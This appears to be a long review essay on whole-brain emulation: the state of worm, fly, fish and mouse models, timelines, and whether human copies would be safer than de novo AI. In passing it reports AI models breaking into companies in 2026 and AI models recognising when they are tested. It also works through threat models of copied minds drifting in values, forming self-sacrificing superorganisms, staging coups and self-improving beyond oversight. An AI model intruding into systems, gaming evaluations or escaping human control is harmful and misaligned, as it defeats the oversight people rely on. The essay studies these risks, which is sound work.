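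BAAIWorm (2024) closed that loop by connecting a detailed model of 136 neurons to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated environment, where the worm zigzags towards a chemical source. Removing synapses disrupted the movement, so it depended at least partly on the network. But the researchers adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity looked right. The model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and essentially one behaviour.

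A different group trained neural networks to predict worm brain activity from recordings of 284 worms, without using the wiring. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. If accuracy kept following the same trend as data increased, extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Worms are hard to emulate partly because they wriggle. Schons notes that the best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that moves freely, because no algorithm can follow its neurons through all its bends. The lack of a digital worm is therefore only partly a reason to expect difficulty with larger brains, but it does mean that nobody has yet completed the whole process from scan to faithful copy for any animal.

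### The fly in a simulated body

Shiu's fly model did surprisingly well for something so simple. It got 91% of 164 predictions right, mostly about which neurons would respond or matter in feeding and grooming. But its neurons are silent unless stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active, and the model does not learn, fly or court.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup whose team includes Shiu, connected this model to a virtual body. Andregg (2026) announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and said that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches the score of the earlier model, which had no body. It seems to measure the accuracy of predictions about neural circuits, and it does not mean that the virtual fly does 91% of what a fly does.

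Two days later Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds the software converts what the body senses into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and moves the body according to the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain.

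Real flies have more than 1,000 of these command neurons, and Eon uses only a handful. Two of them steer, one sets the forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The visual system is connected but "somewhat 'decorative'", because it has little effect on what the fly does.

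The company acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the work doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour. The work is still a real advance, because it shows that activity spreading through a real wiring diagram can select between several sensible actions in a continuous loop with a body. But much of the lifelike appearance comes from the walking controllers, which were not derived from a connectome.

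Outside reactions reflected the two descriptions. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. In *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, Braathen had been wondering whether the uploaded fly could feel pleasure and pain, but began to doubt that it was a full emulation after reading Eon's explanation.

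### Larger maps of flies and fish

The wiring map that Eon used covers only the brain. A newer map covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026, after a decade of work by Google, the Janelia research campus and others.

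Researchers can use the map to trace signals from the senses to the nerves that drive the muscles, and to compare a male nervous system with a female one. It is still a map rather than a model, and like any map of this kind, it is missing information about chemistry and learning. Even with good software, people spent years checking it.

Another map of the fly's nervous system, published in June, suggests that brain-only models may leave out something important. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that the map shows distributed local circuits coordinating behaviour together, which challenges the idea that control is centralised. People rely on their brains more than flies do, but a human emulation would also need a reasonable substitute for the spinal cord and body.

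The larval zebrafish may soon provide a better test of whether wiring can predict activity. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young fish for two hours and then scanned its brain. Google has released a preliminary version of the combined data. Because both kinds of data come from one animal, modellers can predict each neuron's activity from the structure and check the predictions against the recording. So far, models trained on the activity alone predict the next moment much better than longer stretches.

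### Mice and people

The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 400 times as many as the male fly's nervous system, and researchers have so far mapped only small samples of it. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, about 0.2% of the brain. Software identified 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry neurons' outputs, in a volume with about 120,000 neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres.

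Models of the mouse visual cortex have had impressive but limited success. The Allen Institute built a detailed model of about 52,000 neurons, and experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. Another study found that the model didn't match a different kind of electrical recording until researchers changed some connections and added feedback from elsewhere in the brain. A separate group trained a neural network on 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex, and it could then predict how individual neurons would respond to new videos. This network is useful for experiments, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because it computes those responses differently from the brain.

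Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have simulated a brain model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. The model's connections are educated guesses based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers. The project shows that a computer can already run a model of this size, but the model doesn't contain anyone's memories, and the field mainly lacks data.

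The Stanford Digital Brain Project will collect a great deal of human data, though not the kind an emulation needs. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years (about 140 hours per person), and that questions remain about how useful and feasible this will be. In the first experiments, volunteers will watch, listen to, remember and describe natural scenes while one scanner locates brain activity to within about a millimetre and another times it to within about a millisecond.

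According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team hopes that a model that has to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can, and perhaps in as much detail as invasive recordings. This is worth testing, but a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and if two neighbours swapped their firing patterns, the scanners would probably record the same thing. The project could produce an excellent predictor of brain scans, and perhaps help patients, without getting much closer to copying anyone's brain.

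### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons thinks researchers with about $100 million could accurately emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young zebrafish, within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for around $1 billion, and the first human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He acknowledges that these figures are optimistic. His error bars allow for ten times the cost, another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 years for the human, which would move the human model to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He makes no similar allowance for better-than-expected progress. His cost for the human model also looks low compared with his estimate of $100 billion for the first connectome alone, so he must be counting on scanning getting much cheaper.

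Even the late 2040s date is for a generic brain, because Schons expects the first models to combine data from many brains. The Allen Institute writes that scientists now think human emulation will eventually happen, but the field is tiny for such a large task. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

AGI will probably come before whole-brain emulation. Someone who thought AGI was still twenty years away would expect it slightly before Schons's optimistic date for emulation. De novo AI is already proving famous theorems and speeding up its own development. Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years for superintelligent brain-like AI only just reaches the 2050s. For emulation to come first, AI progress would have to slow down a lot, or emulation would need far more money and some luck.

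AI could help emulation catch up. It is already taking over the tracing and proofreading of neurons. In 2023, this work looked like the largest cost of mapping a mouse brain. The Wellcome Trust estimated it at $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for imaging. AI could also compress the images, design experiments and search for rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

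Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. Chemicals take time to soak into tissue, and gels take time to swell. Neurons grown in a dish need months to mature before they are very useful for experiments, and an experiment on what a synapse does over a week takes a week. Researchers can speed up imaging by buying more microscopes, but finishing those 16,000 microscope-years in a month would take about 190,000 microscopes, which would have to be built first. Researchers would also have to learn the rules, test them on at least one whole mouse and then scan a person, largely in that order. Even with unlimited help from superintelligent AI, a year or more seems a reasonable guess for the whole process.

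Schons took up emulation mainly because he hoped it would reduce the risks from advanced AI by giving AI models thought and behaviour taken directly from human brains. He is now less sure that it would, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on what emulations could do for science and medicine.

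## Why a faithful emulation might be safer, and how faithful it must be

Schons's original hope, that copying human brains would make advanced AI less dangerous, used to be common among people who worried about AI. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. The poll is weak evidence because the participants were enthusiasts, but the arguments for the idea are much stronger.

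### The case for trusting a copy

The central premise is that a copy inherits the values of the person it came from. Bostrom grants that a sufficiently accurate copy would keep all of the person's beliefs, desires and personality. Eth thinks that a correctly built emulation would be generally safe even without much work on AI safety. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called emulations a "relatively known quantity" because they have our values. She added that this has its downsides, which she illustrated with a picture of soldiers marching.

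Another premise is that we already know a lot about human psychology. Salamon argued that developers could use this knowledge before any emulation existed, both to select candidates and to design institutions that would give emulations a reason to behave well. It is much harder to prepare this way for an AI whose psychology nobody has seen yet.

Developers could also screen the copies themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. As Salamon pointed out, testers could return a copy to an earlier saved state and try again. The restored copy wouldn't remember failing an honesty test, so it wouldn't be on guard during the next one as a person would.

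Finally, Eth thinks that because brains are resilient to minor disturbances, small mistakes in an emulation might do little harm. He sees no reason to expect the same of de novo AI.

The rest of the case depends heavily on this tolerance. No real copy will be perfect, so the person's values will survive only if the remaining errors don't affect them much. Findings from psychology will also apply only if the copy's mind is human enough.

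### When intelligence survives and kindness doesn't

Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak, which supports Eth's view. But some kinds of brain damage change how people treat others while leaving much of their intelligence intact.

Much of the evidence concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps process emotion. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, patients with damage there can be indifferent to violations of moral rules and have little empathy for the victims. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that such patients are more likely than other people to endorse harming one person to benefit a larger number. Some philosophers would make the same choice, but the patients made it without the slight sweating that healthy people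 tend to show when they consider these dilemmas. Healthy people who sweat more are less willing to endorse the harm.

Brain damage in childhood can harm character more, and intellect less, than damage in adulthood. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies with this pattern, and describes two people injured in early childhood who lacked empathy and behaved amorally. This slightly favours copying adults. An adult's brain has already learned a great deal about right and wrong, whereas a generic brain would have to learn it using circuits its makers may have got wrong.

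The type of damage also matters. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies covering 236,360 people, found criminal risk behaviour in more than half of patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, but in only about 10% of those with Alzheimer's disease, which destroys memory. An emulation with a terrible memory might therefore be safer than one that remembers everything but has a subtle fault in its frontal circuits. A single accuracy score, such as "98% of synapses correct", would not distinguish between them.

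The connections between brain regions matter as well as the regions themselves. *Forensic neuropathology* describes a 2025 study in which Kletenik and colleagues examined 17 people with brain injuries associated with criminal behaviour and found damage to several long-distance tracts, including one that links parts of the frontal cortex to other regions. Software that repeatedly failed to trace such fibres could disconnect the same regions in an emulation, even if the emulation included every neuron.

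Brain damage doesn't reliably make people criminals, however. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* found that 25 of the 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour had injuries affecting one network centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but so did 22 patients with no reported crimes. The patients' behaviour had already caused concern, so the sample probably makes the link look stronger than it is. Many scanning errors would also be scattered rather than concentrated in one place like an injury. The clinical evidence shows that a person can lose their decency and keep most of their abilities, but not how often this would happen to emulations.

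Commercial developers would notice some of these failures. The patient in *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* had good cognitive performance but was impulsive, socially disinhibited and bad at his job, so an employer would reject a copy like him. A copy that was patient, punctual and good at its work but didn't care what happened to anybody would be more worrying, because developers might not notice anything wrong.

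### Small errors in how a copy learns

The sceptical strategy memo from 2026 suggests that an emulation's learning rules are the most likely source of trouble. It says that fast signalling between neurons is fairly robust, but that the processes that change a brain over hours and days are sensitive to small differences in chemistry. For example, common antidepressants alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, as does losing sleep. Hormones and stress also affect long-term learning. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects people's cognitive style.

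On this view, a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would still talk coherently, but it would gradually change, like somebody taking the wrong drug for years. Its friends would recognise it, but its learning, emotional control and personality would be different. It might also enter states that no living brain could reach, in which nobody could predict its behaviour.

The comparison between an emulation's errors and the effects of antidepressants is good, but it could be too reassuring. Most people who take antidepressants remain as decent as they were before. However, drug companies test many compounds and doctors prescribe the ones that people tolerate, whereas nobody will have selected an emulation's errors for being harmless.

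A hypothetical copy of a nurse called Maria is accurate for thirty seconds at a time. Its neurons signal exactly as hers did, but its learning rule strengthens memories of insults slightly more than it should. On a scale where 0% is Maria's original concern for strangers and 100% is complete indifference, we can suppose that every thirty seconds of waking life produces an error of one millionth of the scale.

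Whether that matters depends on whether the errors cancel out. After n half-minutes, the shift is typically √n millionths if each error is equally likely to make her warmer or colder, and n millionths if they all make her colder. In the last column of the table, friends, habits and remorse also undo 1% of any existing shift each day.

| Time awake | Random errors | All in one direction | One direction, partly corrected |
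|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| One day (16 hours) | 0.004% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| One year | 0.08% | 70% | 19% |

After a day, the copy remembers a colleague's rude remark slightly better than Maria would, and a patient's thanks slightly worse. Maria's sister could talk to it all evening without noticing a difference. After a year, it has many memories of people letting it down. It trusts its colleagues less and helps strangers less readily, and it can give sensible reasons for both. It isn't lying or confused, and any thirty seconds of its conversation would still sound like Maria.

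Eth's view that small errors are tolerable is therefore plausible for random noise, but much less so for an error repeated at every synapse of a certain type. Mistakes in a learning rule are likely to be repeated in this way, because the software would apply the same rule billions of times. The correction in the last column helps a lot, but the copy would have to use the same faulty rule to learn from its friends and its regrets.

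One way to limit value drift is to run each copy only briefly. Shulman suggested that emulations could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed, and replaced by new copies from the same saved state. A copy of Maria that restarted every morning would never drift by more than 0.19%, but it would forget each day's work. For longer jobs, Shulman proposed saving a new state once the copy had learned what it needed, though that state would also include the drift up to that point.

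### Filling the gaps with machine learning

A team that used machine learning to replace the brain's unknown learning rules would write a flexible rule with adjustable parameters φ, run the model and change φ to reduce something like

L(φ) = (mismatch with recorded brain activity) + λ × (failures at set tasks)

where λ is the importance the team gives to getting tasks right.

The first term does little to identify Maria's own rule if the recordings are short. Over thirty seconds, her rule and the faulty one differ by a millionth of the scale, so they get practically the same score. The second term can separate rules over longer periods, but it gives a better score to whichever rule makes the model better at the tasks. If Maria sometimes stopped work to comfort a crying colleague, a rule that made her less likely to do so might score better than her own.

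The team could also reward the model for acting kindly. But then the team's main evidence that the copy was kind would be that it had learned to act kindly in training, and developers already have that sort of evidence about language models. The argument for trusting an emulation was supposed to be stronger, because the copy would be kind for the same reasons Maria was. That argument no longer applies to any part of the mind that training has filled in.

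Some uses of machine learning are much less troubling than adjusting a whole model until it performs well, because they recover information about the original brain instead of doing without it. In mouse cortex, for example, a synapse's size reliably indicates its strength, so software could estimate strengths from images, and researchers could check the estimates against measurements of real synapses.

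Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggested that early emulations might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" that developers had gradually altered, often in novel ways, to improve their performance. A business or state that waited for something more trustworthy would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage.

In his earlier paper, Shulman expected most experimental changes to an emulation, such as imitating the effects of drugs or neurosurgery, to leave it cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Developers would discard these obvious failures, so the main danger comes from the altered copies that worked well. Developers would keep those, and nobody would know whether they were still kind unless someone had tested them for it.

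### Testing whether a copy stays faithful

The most direct test of an emulation's fidelity would be to let the original and the copy live for a year and then compare them, but scanning destroys the brain, so researchers would need other comparisons.

Researchers could begin with animals. For example, they could teach a mouse half of a task, scan its brain, and see whether the copy learned the other half about as quickly as the mouse's littermates did. They could also copy a mother mouse and check whether she still looked after pups after several simulated weeks. Success would be good evidence that the emulation's learning rules were roughly right for mice, but much weaker evidence about shame or a sense of fairness.

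Long records made before the scan would help test a human copy. A volunteer could spend years answering questions and making real decisions while researchers withheld some of the results from the team building the model. If the copy could recall events and explain choices that the team had never seen, its memories and judgement probably came from the scan. But testing the copy when it first runs doesn't show how it will change later.

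Running many copies could reveal slow changes. If 100 copies of Maria started from the same saved state and lived through different simulated months, her faulty rule, left uncorrected, would make them nearly 6% colder on average. If ordinary experience also moved each copy by about 10% in either direction, a single copy's change would reveal little about the fault. But the average of 100 copies would be accurate to within about 1%, so a 6% shift would stand out. Testers would also need to measure how much a real person would change under the same conditions, perhaps by asking volunteers to spend a month in similar isolation.

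The 2026 memo's central estimate for running one emulation is about $40,000 an hour, at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, the month-long test would cost roughly $600 million and a year-long version about $7 billion. The year-long test would take ten weeks to run and a decade-long one would take two years, so a team in a hurry would be tempted to skip the longer tests.

Tests of character also have to convince the copy that they are real. A copy that knows it is software might suspect that any strange temptation was staged, and restoring it from a saved state would erase its memory of earlier tests but not that suspicion. Being able to repeat a test is also not an advantage over other AI, since Anthropic did something similar when it restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcripts. And if the copies are people, the tests involve deceiving them, perhaps distressing them,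 and eventually switching most of them off. Salamon accepted that moral objections might prevent developers from controlling emulations as closely as the technology would allow.

### Choosing whom to copy

Eth expected the first emulations to be more ethical on average than the general population. He argued that more people would want to upload somebody much more ethical than themselves than somebody much less ethical, and that there would probably be a lot of public debate about the choice. Developers would also need only a few suitable people, because they could copy each emulation as many times as they liked.

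He acknowledged that unethical people might be able to pay for their own uploads, and that market forces could matter more than public opinion. In the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which Eth discusses, companies copy whichever workers are most profitable. Hanson thought there was at least weak evidence that these emulations would be more law-abiding and trustworthy than most people today. That may be true, since employers dislike theft, but a reliable worker can still help a bad employer do terrible things.

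Having to destroy the brain would also narrow the choice of people to emulate, because volunteers would have to believe either that they would survive as the copy or that the project was worth dying for. The first belief is not especially rare. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But he expected the best candidates to be chosen for a mix of productivity, views about personal identity and values, so kindness would have to be weighed against other qualities. Screening would also have to distinguish volunteers who were willing to die for the project because they were deeply altruistic from those who were fanatics.

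Psychiatry can help with this, but it has limits. Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024), in *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, describe a 45-year-old man with no legal or medical history who committed crimes because of frontotemporal dementia. Psychiatrists could not determine his risk of reoffending at the first assessment, but later judged it to be low based on how his illness had developed. His clean record had not predicted what a change in his brain would do. The psychiatrists at least knew his disease, whereas nobody has ever treated a person with a faulty simulated learning rule.

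Screening the volunteer and checking the copy are therefore separate jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95% chance that the volunteer is good and a 70% chance that the copy preserves that goodness. The chance of getting a good copy is then about 67%. Better screening that raised the first figure to 99% would increase the total only to about 69%, while raising the second figure to 90% would increase it to about 86%. Early projects would probably have much better ways of judging people than of judging copies.

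### An emulated person or an AI?

Eth thought that an emulation would be much easier to screen than a de novo AI, because psychology and psychiatry could help diagnose antisocial tendencies. The 2026 memo takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that researchers can see far more of what happens inside language models and will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing them. It also warns that uploading someone might produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane.

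Some of this disagreement comes from the arguments being made at different times. In 2017, Eth was comparing people with a hypothetical machine. Researchers have since spent years studying language models and developing tools to read their internal activity. They could also record every simulated neuron in an emulation, but they would have to learn to interpret the recordings almost from scratch.

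The memo's case is weaker on predictability. It argues that engineers can build bounded, predictable thinking into an AI more easily than they can get it by emulating a brain. That may be possible in principle, but the models that broke into real companies in 2026 were neither well bounded nor very predictable, even though their developer had tested them at length.

A person's past also provides a kind of evidence about their character that we don't have for any AI. A sixty-year-old candidate for emulation has spent decades dealing with illness, money, rivals and children, with real consequences and usually without thinking that anyone was assessing them. It would be very difficult for someone to fake decency all their life in case a laboratory later wanted to copy them. AI models, by contrast, increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

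But that life took place in a human body, among people of similar ability. The memo expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would face, and the mixed evidence on how people handle power gives that doubt some support. The person's record also counts in the copy's favour only as far as the copy is accurate.

For a decision that depended mainly on good character, I would trust an emulation of a carefully chosen person over any current AI, provided the emulation had passed long tests of fidelity.

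An emulation of unknown fidelity deserves less trust than either a faithful emulation or a language model, because the person's life history may not apply to it and the years of work on language models don't. The first emulations would almost certainly be of unknown fidelity.

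## The dangers of people who run as software

Suppose a laboratory makes a perfect copy of Maria, the nurse whose faulty copy slowly turned cold. The new copy has her memories and her patience, and experience changes it as it would have changed her. Its character gives no more cause for worry than Maria's did, but no human has ever been in its situation. Whoever controls the computer can pause the copy, speed it up, return it to an earlier state, edit it, delete it or make a thousand more. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* suggests that emulations might become very powerful because they could think much faster than people and it might be possible to copy them repeatedly. At first, though, most of that power would belong to whoever owned the hardware.

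### Theft and computer security

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, because a thief could enslave or torture them or learn their secrets. More accurate emulation increases this danger. Suppose Maria knows a hospital password and would give it away in only one interrogation out of 1,000. A thief with her emulation file can question a copy, reset it and try another approach. If the attempts are independent, the thief has about a 63% chance of getting the password within 1,000 attempts and about a 99% chance within 5,000.

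In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and what policy could do about them. They thought the risk of conflict was strongly connected to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

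An emulation needs computing time as people need food and shelter. Someone who breaks into a data centre that can run 10,000 emulations takes 10,000 workers or soldiers from its owner. A government that expected such an attack would have a strong reason to attack first. According to the forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, one of the scenarios Eckersley and Sandberg explored is titled "The Attacker Always Wins".

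Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that publishing emulation technology should make it safer if engineers can secure the computers that run emulations, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Publication would let many groups build emulations at about the same time, so nobody would get a long lead, and it would let outsiders look for flaws in the software. It would also give anyone who stole an emulation the means to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that good security is achievable, and tentatively recommended open research and free software.

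That recommendation looks weaker now. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said that engineers could build computers that are encrypted at every level, but that nobody does because they are less convenient. Ordinary cloud servers process data unencrypted, so their operators could read an emulation's thoughts. Attackers are also improving, and if AGI arrives before emulation, as seems likely, thieves could have help from AI far more capable than the Claude model that broke into a security company in 2026.

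### Whether an early start would be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it broadly safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, shows how much the timing could matter. He generated 100,000 possible histories, in each of which emulation arrives when the last of its requirements does:

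T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For each history, Sandberg calculated how many emulations a million dollars would pay for when emulation first became possible. Computing came last in 56% of the histories. In those, a million dollars never paid for more than one emulation, because a project could start as soon as it could afford one. People would also have had plenty of warning from emulations of smaller animals. Neuroscience came last in 35%. In those histories, computers had kept getting cheaper while researchers were stuck, so a breakthrough could suddenly make large numbers of emulations affordable, in extreme cases billions per million dollars. Sandberg warned that most of the inputs were his own guesses.

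The 2026 memo estimates that an emulation running at five times human speed would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $8,000 for each hour it experiences. No hospital would employ a copied nurse at that price. But if computing became a thousand times cheaper before neuroscientists worked out how synapses learn, the first copy would cost $8 per experienced hour, and hospitals might want a million copies within the year.

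Eckersley and Sandberg's other suggestion about timing partly conflicts with this. They thought it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. With a large stock of scans, many different people could be emulated from the beginning, whereas Sandberg notes that if scanning comes last, a few brains may serve as templates for every emulation. But if neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough is more likely to be sudden and to come when computing is plentiful. Eckersley and Sandberg called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Since the field now lacks data more than computing power, computing may well not arrive last.

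### Copies that act as one organism

A population of copies could be dangerous even if nobody stole any of them. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that in an unregulated market such groups would probably outcompete emulations that each wanted to survive.

Much of the advantage of a group of copies comes from deleting members who don't object. An employer could save Maria's state on a morning when she is rested and interested in her work, and start a fresh copy from it for every short task. If Maria works eight hours a day at an average of 60% of her best, she does 4.8 peak hours of work a day. An employer who starts a new copy every hour gets 24 peak hours a day from one computer, five times as much, and deletes 8,760 copies a year. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies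 in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

Shulman thought some people already have values that would let them accept this. Someone who cares only that a mind like theirs continues might see being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a wild evening. A soldier willing to die once for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

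He illustrates the danger with a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. If the attackers are ordinary individuals, each faces a 90% chance of death, which is a strong reason not to strike. A superorganism would regard the loss as routine, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it. Its survivors would recover their numbers after between three and four doublings, which would take about ten weeks if they doubled every three weeks.

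The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Shulman imagined two hostile states policing a treaty with teams of copies from both sides. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and any member could raise the alarm. They could send only short, public messages, and regular resets would stop them taking military secrets home. But a government could post a loyal copy to watch each resident, either to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

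Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and that contracts would provide most of the same gains. Loyalty is fairly strong in teams and firms but much weaker in nations. Copies that learn different jobs grow apart, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A single template that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. People are already well adapted to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Emulations would also need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, and applying those rights among copies of the same person would then take little extra effort.

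Hanson argues persuasively that superorganisms need not grow until one of them runs the world. But he accepts that all the workers in one occupation might be copies of the same intensely trained person, and would therefore coordinate somewhat better. If they were soldiers or police, the group would already be large enough to carry out a coup. A commenter on Hanson's post added that shared values aren't enough, because a thousand copies who each put themselves first would coordinate no better. The danger therefore depends partly on whom the government or company chose to copy.

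### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a "plausible yet troubling" future shaped by markets. Employers could copy any skilled worker, so they would keep adding copies until wages fell to roughly the cost of running one more. If nurses earned $40 an hour and a copy cost $2 an hour to run, employers would keep copying until the wage had fallen most of the way to $2. Shulman, citing Hanson's work, wrote that the economy might double every few weeks or faster. Hanson told Gizmodo that most emulated people would do desk jobs in virtual offices, while the hardware filled a few huge, hot cities where cooling pipes took up about half the volume. Biological people could not live on such wages, so they would have to live off property and would depend on it being safe from theft.

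The book assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability, so demand for em labour will stay high for a long time. De novo AI has already proved famous theorems, so that assumption now looks wrong. If other AI can do desk jobs more cheaply, few employers will want large numbers of ems. That makes the economy Hanson describes less likely, but emulations with little economic value would be no safer from abuse.

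Hanson doesn't expect copies to resist when their time runs out, because they would have agreed to the terms of their lives before being copied. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* calls this "a huge potential source of conflict", since every copy would be a fully aware person with its own identity. Hanson's book does allow for conflicts between rich and poor clans and between fast and slow ems. Contracts would work better if employers copied only people who didn't mind ending, but the market would then select for an unusual attitude to life and death.

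### Emulations that improve themselves

*The Age of Em* also assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that people can make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an emulation. An emulation might get further without much understanding by running an evolutionary search on its own brain. It would make 100 copies of itself, alter each at random, give them all an intelligence test, keep the highest scorer and repeat the process with that copy.

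The test measures only intelligence, but it can change values too. In each generation, selection shifts them on average by about

i × ρ × σ

where σ is how much values vary among the altered copies, ρ is the correlation between a copy's values and its test score, and i measures how strongly the test selects (about 2.5 when the best of 100 wins). If ρ is zero, values still wander at random, typically by about 7σ over 50 generations. If ρ is only 0.1, selection adds a steady push that reaches 12.5σ over the same period. Such a link is easy to imagine, because a copy that isn't upset about its siblings' deletion will probably concentrate better on the test.

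The people most likely to run such a search are people nobody would choose for it. Destructive scanning might fail, so it would attract people with a high tolerance for risk. The search would also produce a great many psychologically broken copies, and anyone horrified by that would refuse to start. Maria might well refuse, and somebody less squeamish would then become more intelligent than her.

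A cautious emulation could wait a long time between generations so that each improved version could study how to limit further changes to its values. Or it could stop after a modest gain and use its extra intelligence to look for a safer method. Either plan works only if everyone who can run the search is equally restrained. But Shulman expected competition to force emulations to adopt changes that raised productivity, even at some risk of insanity or altered values. The resulting population might eventually have nothing that earlier people valued. Salamon similarly said that emulation is "not a stable resting point".

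Testing would slow the search down. If each generation takes a month to show how intelligent it is, 50 generations take about four years of the emulations' own time, and other emulations running at the same speed would have four years to notice. Biological regulators would have ten months if the emulations ran at five times human speed, and a day and a half at a thousand times. Regulators would probably need their own emulations to keep watch.

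A search that begins with a decent person may go only partly wrong, and a superintelligence with slightly damaged human values could still leave people a future worth having. But humans are also capable of malice, which a machine with wholly alien goals might lack, so some possible outcomes are worse than extinction.

### Harm to the emulations themselves

Emulations may be in danger themselves, because they too may be able to suffer. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which researchers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original (quoted in BioEdge). By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested using virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain system.

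Nobody knows whether the principle is too generous. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness might depend on the particular hardware of neurons, in which case an emulation that copied only the wiring and signals might feel nothing. Sandberg thought that philosophers would start to learn something relevant once they could ask a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain. That test seems weak, because a faithful copy would give the original person's answer whether or not it was conscious. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) makes a similar point about survival, that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would by definition still be enthusiastic. Since asking won't settle the matter, Sandberg's caution is sensible.

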